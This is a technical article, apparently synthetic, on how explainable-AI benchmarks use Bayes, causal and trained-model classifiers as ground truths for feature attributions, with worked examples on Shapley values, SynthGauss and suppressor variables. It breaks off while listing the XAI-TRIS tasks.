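# Bayes, causal and "optimal" classifiers as ground truths for evaluating explanations

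## What it means to judge an explanation against a ground truth

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a patient's test results or a photograph, and returns a label, usually by computing a probability for each possible label. Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and a doctor cannot tell from the weights why the network labelled one patient diabetic and another not. An explainer is a method that takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's output. The explanation is often a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it mattered to the prediction. The score is positive if the feature pushed the prediction towards the label and negative if it pushed the prediction away from it.

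Different explainers give different attribution scores for the same prediction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four explainers to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. One of them, SHAP, gave the patient's body mass index a negative score, and another, Integrated Gradients, gave it a positive score. Such disagreement is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Whether at least one explainer in each such pair must be wrong depends on what would make a score right.

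In other areas of machine learning, researchers compare each answer with a known correct one, called the ground truth. To evaluate explainers, they often choose a reference classifier, an ideal rule for predicting the label, and treat the way it uses the features as the correct answer. The reference may be the Bayes classifier, which makes the best possible prediction from all the features, the causal classifier, which uses only the causes of the label, or what papers loosely call "the optimal predictor". These classifiers can use different features, so an explainer that passes against one may fail against another.

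### Why real data hold no correct explanation

Labels in a photograph dataset record what each photograph shows, but they cannot record which pixels a network will use to recognise it, because that depends on the network as much as on the photograph. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which checking an explainer requires the true explanation of the network's behaviour, but anyone who already had that explanation would not need the explainer.

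Human judgement is the obvious substitute for a ground truth, but it can reward incorrect explanations. The inventors of class activation mapping, an explainer for image networks, drew a box around the region it highlighted and counted an overlap of 50% or more with a box around the object as a success. If a network recognises cars by the highway behind them, an explainer that correctly highlights the highway fails this test, while one that wrongly highlights the car passes. Mucsányi and colleagues see confirmation bias in this way of grading. The online catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German AI research centre DFKI distinguishes plausibility, which is shown by agreement with human annotations, from fidelity (often called faithfulness), which is agreement with how the model computes its output.

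When an explanation looks odd, we also can't tell just by looking at it whether the explainer failed or whether it worked and exposed a flaw in the network.

### What synthetic data seem to supply

A researcher who creates synthetic data writes the rule that turns features into labels, and so knows in advance which features matter. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, sorted more than 400 evaluation metrics from 362 sources into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with ground-truth datasets, either synthetic or annotated by people.

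*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) builds its ground truth in a typical way. Its dataset places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. Only the shape determines the class, so the ground-truth map marks only the shape, and any score on the background counts as an error.

A well-trained network has no reason to use a background that carries no information about the class, but it may not use the whole shape either. It might separate triangles from circles by a single corner. An explainer that marked only that corner would be right about the network but would score badly against a map of the full triangle. *AttributionLab* (2023) says there is "no guarantee" that a network trained on synthetic data uses the features that the designer tied to the labels. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites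 experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features that the designers had encoded.

DFKI points out that all such comparisons assume a model with accurate predictions must have found the intended rule. The inference is safe only if the data allow just one way to predict accurately, and designers do not always manage to build data like that.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

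A synthetic dataset does supply a ground truth, but it can be unclear what that ground truth describes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two notions. The first concerns the data-generating process, the mechanism that produced the features and the labels, and its ground truth is the set of features that determine the label. The second concerns the trained model, and its ground truth is the set of features that change the model's output, even if the model has learned a spurious correlation.

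Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the second notion in their own benchmark. For the tabular part, they built a label from three features by adding sine curves with weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and checking whether the sum exceeded 0.6, then trained a network to predict it. To measure each feature's importance, they lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range and recorded how much the network's output changed, rather than reading importance off the label's weights as earlier benchmarks did. This method works for any model, however inaccurate. Elsewhere in the paper, they measure importance for a time-series classifier with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of only 0.63. The rule behind the labels would be a poor guide to what such a model does, because the model has learned the rule badly.

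Even so, the choice of intervention can determine which explainer scores best. On the tabular data, the plain gradient matched the ground truth almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, while the next-best explainer reached 0.78. The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature, and the ground truth was the change in output after a step of one hundredth, which is very nearly a slope too, so the two had almost the same definition. On black-and-white images of birds, where the intervention removed a whole wing or beak, the gradient scored 0.38.

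*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues firmly that the ground truth should come from the model. Its reasoning is that an explainer explains a model, and that if the ground truth comes from the dataset, a low score might be the fault of either the explainer or a model that never learned the intended rule. This seems right for someone who is debugging a classifier or contesting a refused loan. But a biologist who trains a model only to find out which genes affect a disease wants explanations that are accurate about the disease, not just about the model.

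The biologist's goal also needs a more precise definition than "the features that determine the label". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, describe several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. A fitted function may ignore it, it may add no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, or intervening on it may leave the label's distribution unchanged, which makes it causally irrelevant. They treat these as different scientific questions and warn against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both address the same one. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for measuring feature importance, similarly distinguish importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and in the data-generating process. They define the last through the Bayes-optimal predictor, which they acknowledge has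 to be approximated in practice with a strong trained model.

### A running example

Three variables are enough to show how these notions differ. Let C be a fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. The label Y equals C with probability 0.75 and 1 − C otherwise. E equals Y with probability 0.9 and depends on C only through Y. The causal graph is C → Y → E, so C is a cause of the label and E is an effect of it. For example, C could be exposure to a virus, Y infection, and E a test result. The classifier predicts Y from C and E.

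The Bayes classifier does not depend on the direction of the arrows, and it relies on E because E matches Y more closely than C does. The causal classifier relies only on C because C is the only feature that causes Y. A trained model may rely on C, E or both, and finding out which requires examining the model.

If a model outputs only the value of E, an explainer that gives all the credit to E describes the model correctly but is entirely wrong when judged against the causes of the label.

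### Shapley values in two forms

Many explainers compute or approximate Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Write v(S) for the average output when only the features in the set S are present, with the values they have in the input at hand. Let the features arrive one at a time, note how much v changes as each one arrives, and average over all possible orders of arrival. Two features have two orders, so the share of C is

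φ(C) = ½ [v({C}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({C, E}) − v({E})]

and the shares of C and E add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

The formula does not specify how to treat absent features, but a model requires a value for every feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the two most common ways to fill in the missing values. The interventional (or marginal) form draws the absent features from their overall distribution, independently of the features present. The conditional (or observational) form draws them from their distribution given the features present. The two forms agree if the features are independent of one another.

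In the running example they do not. Take the model that outputs E, at the input C = 1, E = 1. E is 1 half of the time, so v(∅) is 0.5 in both forms, and v is 1 whenever E is present. The difference lies in v({C}):

- Interventional: the draw of E ignores C, so v({C}) stays at 0.5. C gets 0 and E gets 0.5.
- Conditional: E equals C with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so v({C}) rises to 0.7. C gets 0.1 and E gets 0.4.

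In the conditional form, C gets credit even though the model never uses it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model of mortality on four features and left out body mass index. Body mass index still had some importance under the conditional values, because it correlates with features the model used, but it had none under the interventional values.

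Chen and colleagues call the interventional form true to the model and the conditional form true to the data, and they tested each where they expected it to do well. In a model of loan defaults, they set an applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result is somewhat circular because, in a model like theirs, a feature's interventional score is by definition the effect of moving it to its average. The gene result also depended on the model, which was of a sparse type that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. An explanation can also be true to the data without being true to the causes, as in the coin example, where the conditional form still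 gives E four times the credit of C.

Each form has a practical drawback, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The conditional form requires an additional model of how the features relate to each other, and the interventional form can give the classifier combinations of features unlike any in its training data.

Shapley values are also only one way to assign credit to features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, points out that a single model and input can have more than one correct explanation. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is 1, and both features are 1 in the input being explained. An explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient set of features may return either feature alone. The interventional Shapley value splits the credit evenly if each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.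 Both kinds of explanation describe the model accurately.

### Deletion scores

Another family of tests needs no ground truth. A deletion score starts from the full input, replaces features one at a time in order of attributed importance, and tracks the model's probability for the class being explained. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion score starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so a large area is good. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) uses both scores and replaces deleted features with random numbers from a normal distribution. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area.

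The model that outputs E returns 1 when C = 1 and E = 1. If deleted features are replaced with 0, deleting E first takes the output to 0 in one step, while deleting C first leaves it at 1 until E is deleted in the second step. The score therefore favours the explainer that ranks E first, which is correct for this model. The test doesn't use Y, so it doesn't show what determines the label.

At the input C = 0, E = 0, however, replacing either feature with 0 changes nothing, so the score does not distinguish a right ranking from a wrong one. Replacement values are also a problem in real benchmarks. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) recounts an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the value used to replace deleted pixels. A half-deleted image may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sarpong and Commey note that a drop in the output may then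 reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the missing pixels. One remedy is to delete the features throughout the dataset and train a new model on what remains, but that model is not the one being explained. Rawal and colleagues object more broadly that many explainers themselves work by perturbing inputs, so a test that perturbs inputs may favor explainers that share its assumptions.

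## The Bayes classifier as the reference

The Bayes classifier is the rule that makes the best possible prediction for every input. A designer who knows how a dataset is generated can calculate these predictions without training a model. Some benchmarks use the Bayes classifier as their reference, often without naming it. They assume that an accurate model comes close to this rule and must therefore use the same features, but making similar predictions doesn't guarantee that.

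### The Bayes posterior and the Bayes classifier

Suppose that the features X and a label Y, which is either 0 or 1, come from one fixed probability distribution. The Bayes posterior is the true probability that the label is 1, given the features:

p\*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

If p\*(x) is 0.7, then 70% of cases with exactly the features x have the label 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, treat p\* as the ground truth of prediction, but point out that nobody observes its values. A medical record shows whether a patient had an infection, not how likely the infection was.

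A classifier has to turn this probability into a label, and the Bayes classifier picks the label with the lower expected cost. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, that is simply the more probable label:

h\*(x) = 1 if p\*(x) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

When all mistakes have the same loss, no rule that uses the same features makes fewer mistakes on average than the Bayes classifier. Unequal losses change the probability threshold at which the classifier switches its decision. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, so carrying the umbrella minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A Bayes classifier therefore depends on the loss function as well as the data distribution. From here on, we assume equal losses.

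Training pulls a model towards the posterior. If the model outputs a probability p(x), its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − p(X))²] = E[(p(X) − p\*(X))²] + E[(Y − p\*(X))²]

A model's error has two parts, its distance from the posterior p\* and the noise in the labels. No model can remove the noise, so a model can lower its error only by moving closer to p\*. On real data, researchers can measure the total error but not its two parts. A large error may mean that the labels are noisy or that the pattern is too complicated for the model. On synthetic data, researchers can calculate both parts.

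### The posterior in the running example

In the running example, the label Y matches C with probability 0.75 and E with probability 0.9. The odds of Y = 1 are therefore three to one (0.75/0.25) when C = 1 and one to three when C = 0. E = 1 then multiplies the odds by nine (0.9/0.1), and E = 0 divides them by nine. When both features are 1, the odds are 27 to 1, so the probability that Y = 1 is 27/28, or 0.964.

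Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Since ln 3 is 1.10 and ln 9 is 2.20, C adds or subtracts 1.10 and E adds or subtracts 2.20:

| C | E | Share of cases | P(Y = 1 given C, E) | Log-odds from C | Log-odds from E | Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.964 | +1.10 | +2.20 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −1.10 | +2.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +1.10 | −2.20 | 0 |
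| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.036 | −1.10 | −2.20 | 0 |

The posterior depends on both C and E, but C is never strong enough to outweigh E, so the Bayes classifier always outputs the value of E. It is therefore the same model used above to compare the two forms of Shapley value. Interventional Shapley values for its decisions give C no credit, while an explanation of the posterior's log-odds gives C a third of the credit. A benchmark that scores explainers against "the Bayes-optimal model" has to specify whether that model is the classifier or the posterior.

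It also has to specify the form of Shapley value. At C = 1, E = 1 the log-odds are 3.30, compared with an average of 0. The interventional form divides this into 1.10 for C and 2.20 for E, as in the table. The conditional form gives 1.32 for C and 1.98 for E.

A model could ignore C and output a probability of 0.9 when E = 1 and 0.1 when E = 0. If we round its probabilities to labels, it is right 90% of the time, as often as the Bayes classifier. It is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, the label is 1 in 90% of the cases where it outputs 0.9. Only its squared error reveals that it ignores C, at 0.090 compared with 0.080 for the posterior. Accuracy and calibration therefore can't show that a model uses the same features as the posterior.

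### How XAI-Bench builds its reference

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released a benchmark called XAI-Bench to solve a practical problem. Conditional Shapley values require a separate conditional distribution for every possible set of present features, and real datasets rarely contain enough examples to estimate them all. XAI-Bench avoids the estimation by starting from a known distribution:

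1. The designer chooses how the features vary. In the main experiments they follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and the same correlation ρ between every pair.
2. The designer chooses a function h and sets each label to h(x). In the linear version, h is a weighted sum of the features with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. A model f learns from samples of this data.
4. For one input and each set S of features, the benchmark computes v(S) for the model f in the conditional form. For Gaussian features, a standard formula gives the conditional distribution.
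5. The benchmark combines the values v(S) into Shapley values and measures how well an explainer's scores correlate with them.

The labels contain no noise, so h is the best possible predictor. These datasets are regression tasks, but h corresponds to the posterior for a classifier. Using h in the fourth step would give the Bayes reference, but Liu and colleagues use the trained model f. Their "ground-truth Shapley values" therefore combine the true distribution of the features with whatever function the model learned, and an explainer does not score lower because the model learned h badly.

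An explanation can still score lower for ignoring a feature that the model ignores, because the conditional form gives such features credit if they correlate with ones the model uses. In the linear version with two features and ρ = 0.5, suppose the first feature has weight zero in the label and the model has learned the rule perfectly. The conditional form still gives that feature a quarter of the credit at the input (1, 1).

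This affects which explainer scores best. On a neural network trained on nonlinear data with ρ = 0.5, the best explainer was SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed to account for dependence between features. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference, compared with 0.81 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. Liu and colleagues note that the result fits SHAPR's purpose. But SHAPR estimates the same conditional quantity that the reference contains, so its high score is good evidence that it estimates that quantity well, but not that the quantity is the right explanation of the network. XAI-Bench can also compute interventional values.

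### SynthGauss and its theorem

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) criticised earlier synthetic datasets, including those of XAI-Bench, because a model trained on them might predict accurately by using features correlated with those that determine the label, instead of the determining features themselves. Its own benchmark includes a data generator, SynthGauss, designed so that a model must use the determining features to be accurate.

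The released dataset has 5,000 points with 20 features each, and the default settings divide the points into ten clusters. The centre of cluster k has the value 6 on feature k and 0 on every other feature. Within a cluster, each feature varies independently around the centre with a standard deviation of 1. Any two centres are about 8.5 apart, so the clusters hardly overlap.

Each cluster has its own labelling rule. The generator draws a mask m, which switches each feature on with probability 0.25, and a weight w between −1 and 1 for each feature. The score of a point x in cluster k is the weighted sum of the features that are switched on:

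s(x) = Σⱼ mₖⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

A sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability, and every point whose probability is above the dataset's median gets the label 1. The mask is the ground-truth explanation for every point in the cluster.

In the median step, the generator compares each probability with a fixed cut-off instead of drawing the label at random, so the labels contain no noise. A point has the label 1 exactly when s(x) exceeds some threshold t. The Bayes posterior is therefore 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and the Bayes classifier is the labelling rule, with an accuracy of practically 100%.

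The guarantee is Theorem 1 in the appendix, which has three conditions:

- The features are independent of one another.
- The clusters are unambiguous and far apart compared with their width.
- Each cluster has a single ground-truth explanation, with a clear order of importance among the features that influence the label.

Under these conditions, according to the theorem, "the most accurate model" will adhere to the ground-truth explanation of each cluster. In the main text, however, Agarwal and colleagues claim this for "any accurate model", a much stronger claim that their proof does not address. The difference matters for their own models, which fall well short of the best possible accuracy on the synthetic data (90.32% for the neural network and 81.76% for the logistic regression). The logistic regression could not follow the ground truth in any case, because it has one weight per feature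 for the whole dataset and each of the ten clusters has a different mask.

### Testing the proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a model M has the highest possible accuracy, but in some cluster its most important features differ from those of the labelling rule, either in their order or because M uses an additional feature. Agarwal and colleagues construct a model M′ whose most important features exactly match those of the rule. They state that M′ is more accurate than M, which contradicts the assumption that M was the best.

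They give no argument for that statement, and it can be false. M′ may be exactly as accurate as M, in which case there is no contradiction. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, and many different scores fall on the same side. Set the threshold to 0 for simplicity, write w·x for the correct score, and let k be a feature that the mask switches off. Now consider the score

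(w·x)(1 + xₖ²)

The second factor is at least 1, so it never changes the sign of the first. A model with this score makes the same decision as the labelling rule on every input. It is as accurate as any model can be, but its score depends on an irrelevant feature.

A two-feature example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the label is 1 when x₁ is positive, so x₂ is irrelevant, and compare the score x₁ with the score x₁(1 + x₂²) at the input (2, 2). For the plain score, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For the modified score, it is 5 for x₁ and 8 for x₂, so a gradient-based explainer ranks the irrelevant feature first. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the interventional Shapley values of the modified score are 7 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. These gradients and Shapley values are correct for the modified model, but a benchmark that compared them with the mask would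 count the credit for x₂ as an error.

Ordinary training may be unlikely to produce such a contrived function, but then the guarantee depends on how training algorithms behave and not on accuracy. Some people also have a motive to choose an unusual model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers sets of models that perform about equally well. It reports that swapping one model in such a set for another can leave every prediction the same and yet mislead explainers, and that comparison with an ideal ground truth hides the difference. Such a comparison can hide the use of a protected attribute.

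The proof also fails in clusters where all the points have the same label, which are not rare in SynthGauss. On average, two or three of the ten masks include the feature on which their cluster's centre has the value 6, and that value can push the whole cluster to one side of the threshold. If this feature has a weight of 0.8 and four others have weights of 0.5, the average score in the cluster is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The threshold is usually near 0, because most clusters have an average score of 0, so only about one point in 10,000 lands on the other side. A model that outputs 1 for all of the cluster's roughly 500 points, without using any of the five features to tell them apart, will almost certainly make no mistakes.

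Another problem is that the best model needs some features outside the mask. Each cluster has its own weights, so a model has to detect which cluster a point belongs to before it can apply the right ones. Suppose the mask of cluster 3 leaves out feature 3. The ground truth then gives feature 3 no importance for the points in that cluster, even though its value of around 6 identifies them. If an explainer replaces that value with one drawn from the rest of the dataset, usually near 0, the point no longer looks like a member of cluster 3, and the decision may change. An explainer that measures such changes is right to give feature 3 some credit, but this counts as a mistake under the mask, even when the model is the Bayes classifier.

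The same fact undermines the condition that the features be independent. They are independent within each cluster but not across the whole dataset. A value near 6 on feature 3 implies that features 1 and 2 are probably near 0.

### What high accuracy does guarantee

A weaker version of the theorem still holds. The most accurate model must make the same decisions as the Bayes classifier on practically all the data that can occur. In a cluster with both labels, it must therefore place its decision boundary where the labelling rule does, and the angle of that boundary reflects the weights. This is true even of the modified score, (w·x)(1 + xₖ²). At the boundary w·x is 0, so the gradient of the score is w multiplied by a positive number, and its component for feature k is 0. An explainer that examines gradients only at the boundary would recover the mask and the order of the weights. Away from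 the boundary, where most of the points lie, accuracy constrains the decision but not the score. It constrains neither at inputs that never occur in the data, which explainers create whenever they replace features.

Noisy labels would give a stronger guarantee, because they would determine the score as well as the decision. If SynthGauss drew each label at random with the probability from the sigmoid, the posterior would be a smooth function of the score. By the decomposition of squared error, any model that gave different probabilities for inputs that occur would have a larger expected error. The modified score would therefore have a larger error than the plain one, because its probabilities are too extreme. This argument applies only to models at or very near the minimum expected error, and it does not cover inputs outside the data.

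With the median cut-off, even the posterior is an awkward reference. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is 0 at almost every input, including for the features that the mask marks as important.

The published OpenXAI results avoid these problems because they do not use the masks. Agarwal and colleagues report "ground-truth faithfulness" only for logistic regression models, using the model's own coefficients as the ground truth. On a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, the plain gradient agreed perfectly with the coefficients on which features matter most, while SHAP scored 0.195 out of 1, barely above the 0.149 for random scores. The gradient's perfect result follows from the definitions, since the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients multiplied by a single number. SHAP's low score is weaker evidence against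 it than it seems, because SHAP estimates how much a feature's value contributed to one prediction. That contribution depends on how far the value is from average, whereas a coefficient does not.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Several newer benchmarks no longer infer what a model uses from its accuracy. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenXAI's theorem as proven for the most accurate possible model, but adds that it offers no guarantee for the imperfect models that training produces. It pairs each of its tabular datasets with a neural network whose weights are set by hand. In the simplest pair, the network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. These additions cancel out when the network converts the scores into probabilities, so the features should get no credit. Explanations can be checked against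 these networks because the designers know how each one computes its output. The networks also have perfect accuracy, but the counterexample shows that this alone would not be enough. This approach also revealed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), which studies interactions between features, tests explainers separately on the true function and on trained models. In the first test, the function that generated the data replaces the model, so any error must come from the explainer. One such function is x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, where only the third and fourth features interact. The second test uses random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy samples of the same function. Any additional error there mixes the explainer's mistakes with the model's, including interactions that the model learned but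 that are absent from the true function. Running both tests shows how much worse an explainer does on trained models than on the true function, which a single comparison with the labelling rule cannot show.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure importance by intervening on the trained model and take no part of their ground truth from the labelling rule. They do this even for their tabular network, whose F1 score of 0.98 is high enough that many designers would have treated the rule as a description of the network.

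Other recent work keeps the older approach. The dataset in *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) includes a table showing which features are connected to the target by the rules that generated the data. For the target promotional spending, the table marks household size, number of purchases and total spending as relevant, and age as irrelevant. The paper presents this table as "the true underlying explanatory structure". This description is accurate for the data, but not necessarily for a model trained on them.

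Baer (2026) is more cautious in presenting *xaitimesynth*, a software package for time series. The package adds a distinctive pattern, such as a pulse or a burst of oscillation, to background noise and records the pattern's position as the ground truth. Baer assumes, without a theorem like OpenXAI's, that a highly accurate model "likely relies on that feature", and warns that this assumption can fail if the generator leaves other differences between the classes.

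Such differences are easy to introduce by accident. Suppose one class contains an upward pulse and the other an oscillation around zero, and the designer subtracts the mean from every series. The pulse raises the mean of its series, so the subtraction lowers the background in that class but not in the other. The background now carries information about the class, and the Bayes classifier for the centered data uses it, but the recorded ground truth still marks only the pulse or oscillation.

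## Features that improve prediction without being related to the label

Subtracting the mean accidentally gave the background some information about the class, but a background can help a classifier even without such information. A patch of sky in a photograph shows how bright the day was. A network can use this to correct the colors of the animal in front for the light, even though the brightness doesn't reveal whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The patch is then a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of the label but improves prediction by helping remove noise from another feature.

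The Bayes classifier relies on suppressors, features that improve prediction without being related to the label. A benchmark that uses this classifier as the reference therefore treats an explanation as correct when it assigns importance to suppressors. Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin count this as an error.

### Two examples

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, explain the problem with two small datasets. The simpler one, Example B, has a label Y, a nuisance feature X₂ that is independent of Y, and a second feature that mixes the two:

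X₁ = Y − X₂

X₂ alone cannot predict the label Y, and X₁ is only a noisy copy of Y. But X₁ + X₂ equals Y exactly, so the best linear model gives both features a weight of 1 and makes no errors.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex makes better diagnoses than one that uses only the marker. Sex is a suppressor here, and a clinician who learns that it influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

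In Example A the second feature reveals only part of the noise. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ consists entirely of noise, so it is independent of Y. But because the two noises are correlated, X₂ gives a clue to the noise in X₁. When X₂ = x₂, the expected noise in X₁ is (c s₁/s₂) x₂. The Bayes classifier subtracts this estimate and outputs the sign of what remains:

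score = x₁ − (c s₁/s₂) x₂

The general formula for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix Σ gives the same answer. The best weights are Σ⁻¹ multiplied by the difference between the class means. Here that difference is (2, 0), so the weights are proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂).

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are proportional to (1, −1.01), so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. Subtracting the weighted suppressor reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. Accuracy rises from Φ(1/√0.8) = 0.868 with X₁ alone to Φ(1/√0.288) = 0.969 with both features, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Adding the suppressor therefore removes about three quarters of the errors, even though it is unrelated to the label.

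At the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1, the suppressor X₂ reverses the decision. Given X₁ alone, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.78. But given X₂ as well, noise has probably raised X₁ by about 1.01, so the score is 0.5 − 1.01 = −0.51 and the probability falls to 0.03.

### The statistical association property

Haufe's group proposes a minimum requirement for explainers, the statistical association property. An explainer has it if non-zero importance for a feature always implies that the feature and the label are statistically dependent:

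feature j gets importance ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y

In practice, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. In both examples, any credit for X₂ violates the property.

An explainer can have this property and still ignore features that are associated with the label. Even one that gave every feature a score of zero would have it. The property also doesn't test whether the model uses a feature. In the running example, C and E are both associated with Y, so an explainer with the property could still give C all the credit for a model that outputs E. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

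### Which explainers have the property

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what a range of explainers return for the Bayes classifier in Example A. Most of them assign importance to X₂ whenever the noises are correlated. The table shows what five of these methods return for the case above. The methods in the first three rows explain the score at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1, and those in the last two describe the model as a whole.

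| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 1 | −1.01 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 0.50 | −1.01 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.01 | −0.52 |
| Permutation importance (accuracy lost) | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Pattern (covariance with the score) | 1.29 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same result as the interventional Shapley values if it starts from an input of zeros, and LIME approximately recovers the gradient. Permutation importance shuffles one feature across the dataset and records how much accuracy the model loses. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor, because reaching the nearest point on the decision boundary means raising X₁ by 0.25 and lowering X₂ by 0.26.

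Conditional Shapley values give X₂ a nonzero value even though they take the distribution of the features into account. X₂ alone doesn't change the expected score, so its contribution is zero when it is added first. Adding it after X₁ changes the score a great deal, and the Shapley value averages over both orders.

Wilming and colleagues warn that looking only at the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of X₁. But weights depend on units, and recording X₂ in smaller units would shrink its weight. It is fairer to compare the weights after multiplying each by its feature's standard deviation. In Example A, the result for the suppressor is c s₁ in absolute value, which is always less than the √(1 + s₁²) for X₁. The suppressor's typical contribution is therefore smaller, though it can still get more credit at individual inputs,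 as in the table.

A few methods give X₂ exactly zero. Pattern, which dates from a 2014 paper on brain imaging, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score. FIRM and M-plots look at how the average score changes with the value of one feature. For the Bayes classifier all three return zero, because subtracting the predicted noise leaves a score that is independent of X₂. (The published Pattern formula for X₁ omits the variance of the label, but this does not affect the zero for X₂.)

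That success depends on the model being close to optimal. A cruder model might use x₁ alone as its score. There seems to be no reason to credit X₂ in this case, since the model doesn't use it and it is independent of the label. Pattern still assigns X₂ an importance of c s₁ s₂ = 0.51, which is its covariance with the score. FIRM and M-plots also wrongly credit X₂, because the average score rises by 1.01 for each unit of X₂. The gradient, which failed on the Bayes classifier, correctly gives X₂ zero.

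### Benchmarks with suppressors

The linear benchmark by Wilming and colleagues tested these methods on 100 datasets of 1,000 8×8-pixel images. The class determined the brightness of blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor, independent of the class, determined the brightness of blobs in the upper left and upper right. The two patterns overlapped in the upper left, so a classifier could measure the distractor in the upper right and subtract it from the upper left. Correlated noise covered the whole image.

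With the strongest signal, logistic regression reached near-perfect accuracy. The gradient, SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and several other explainers gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance gave that corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor. The researchers graded each importance map by how reliably it scored pixels related to the class higher than the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. LIME and permutation importance leveled off at around 0.6, while Pattern, FIRM and two versions of Pattern for neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1.

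PatternNet and PatternAttribution can also explain single images, but their maps for one image closely matched their average maps for the dataset and hardly resembled the image. The researchers suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. That suits a benchmark in which the correct answer is the same for every image, but it is a drawback in a method meant to explain individual predictions.

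Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to nonlinear problems. Their images are 64 pixels by 64 and contain T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block pieces familiar from Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** one class has a T near the upper left corner, and the other an L near the lower right.
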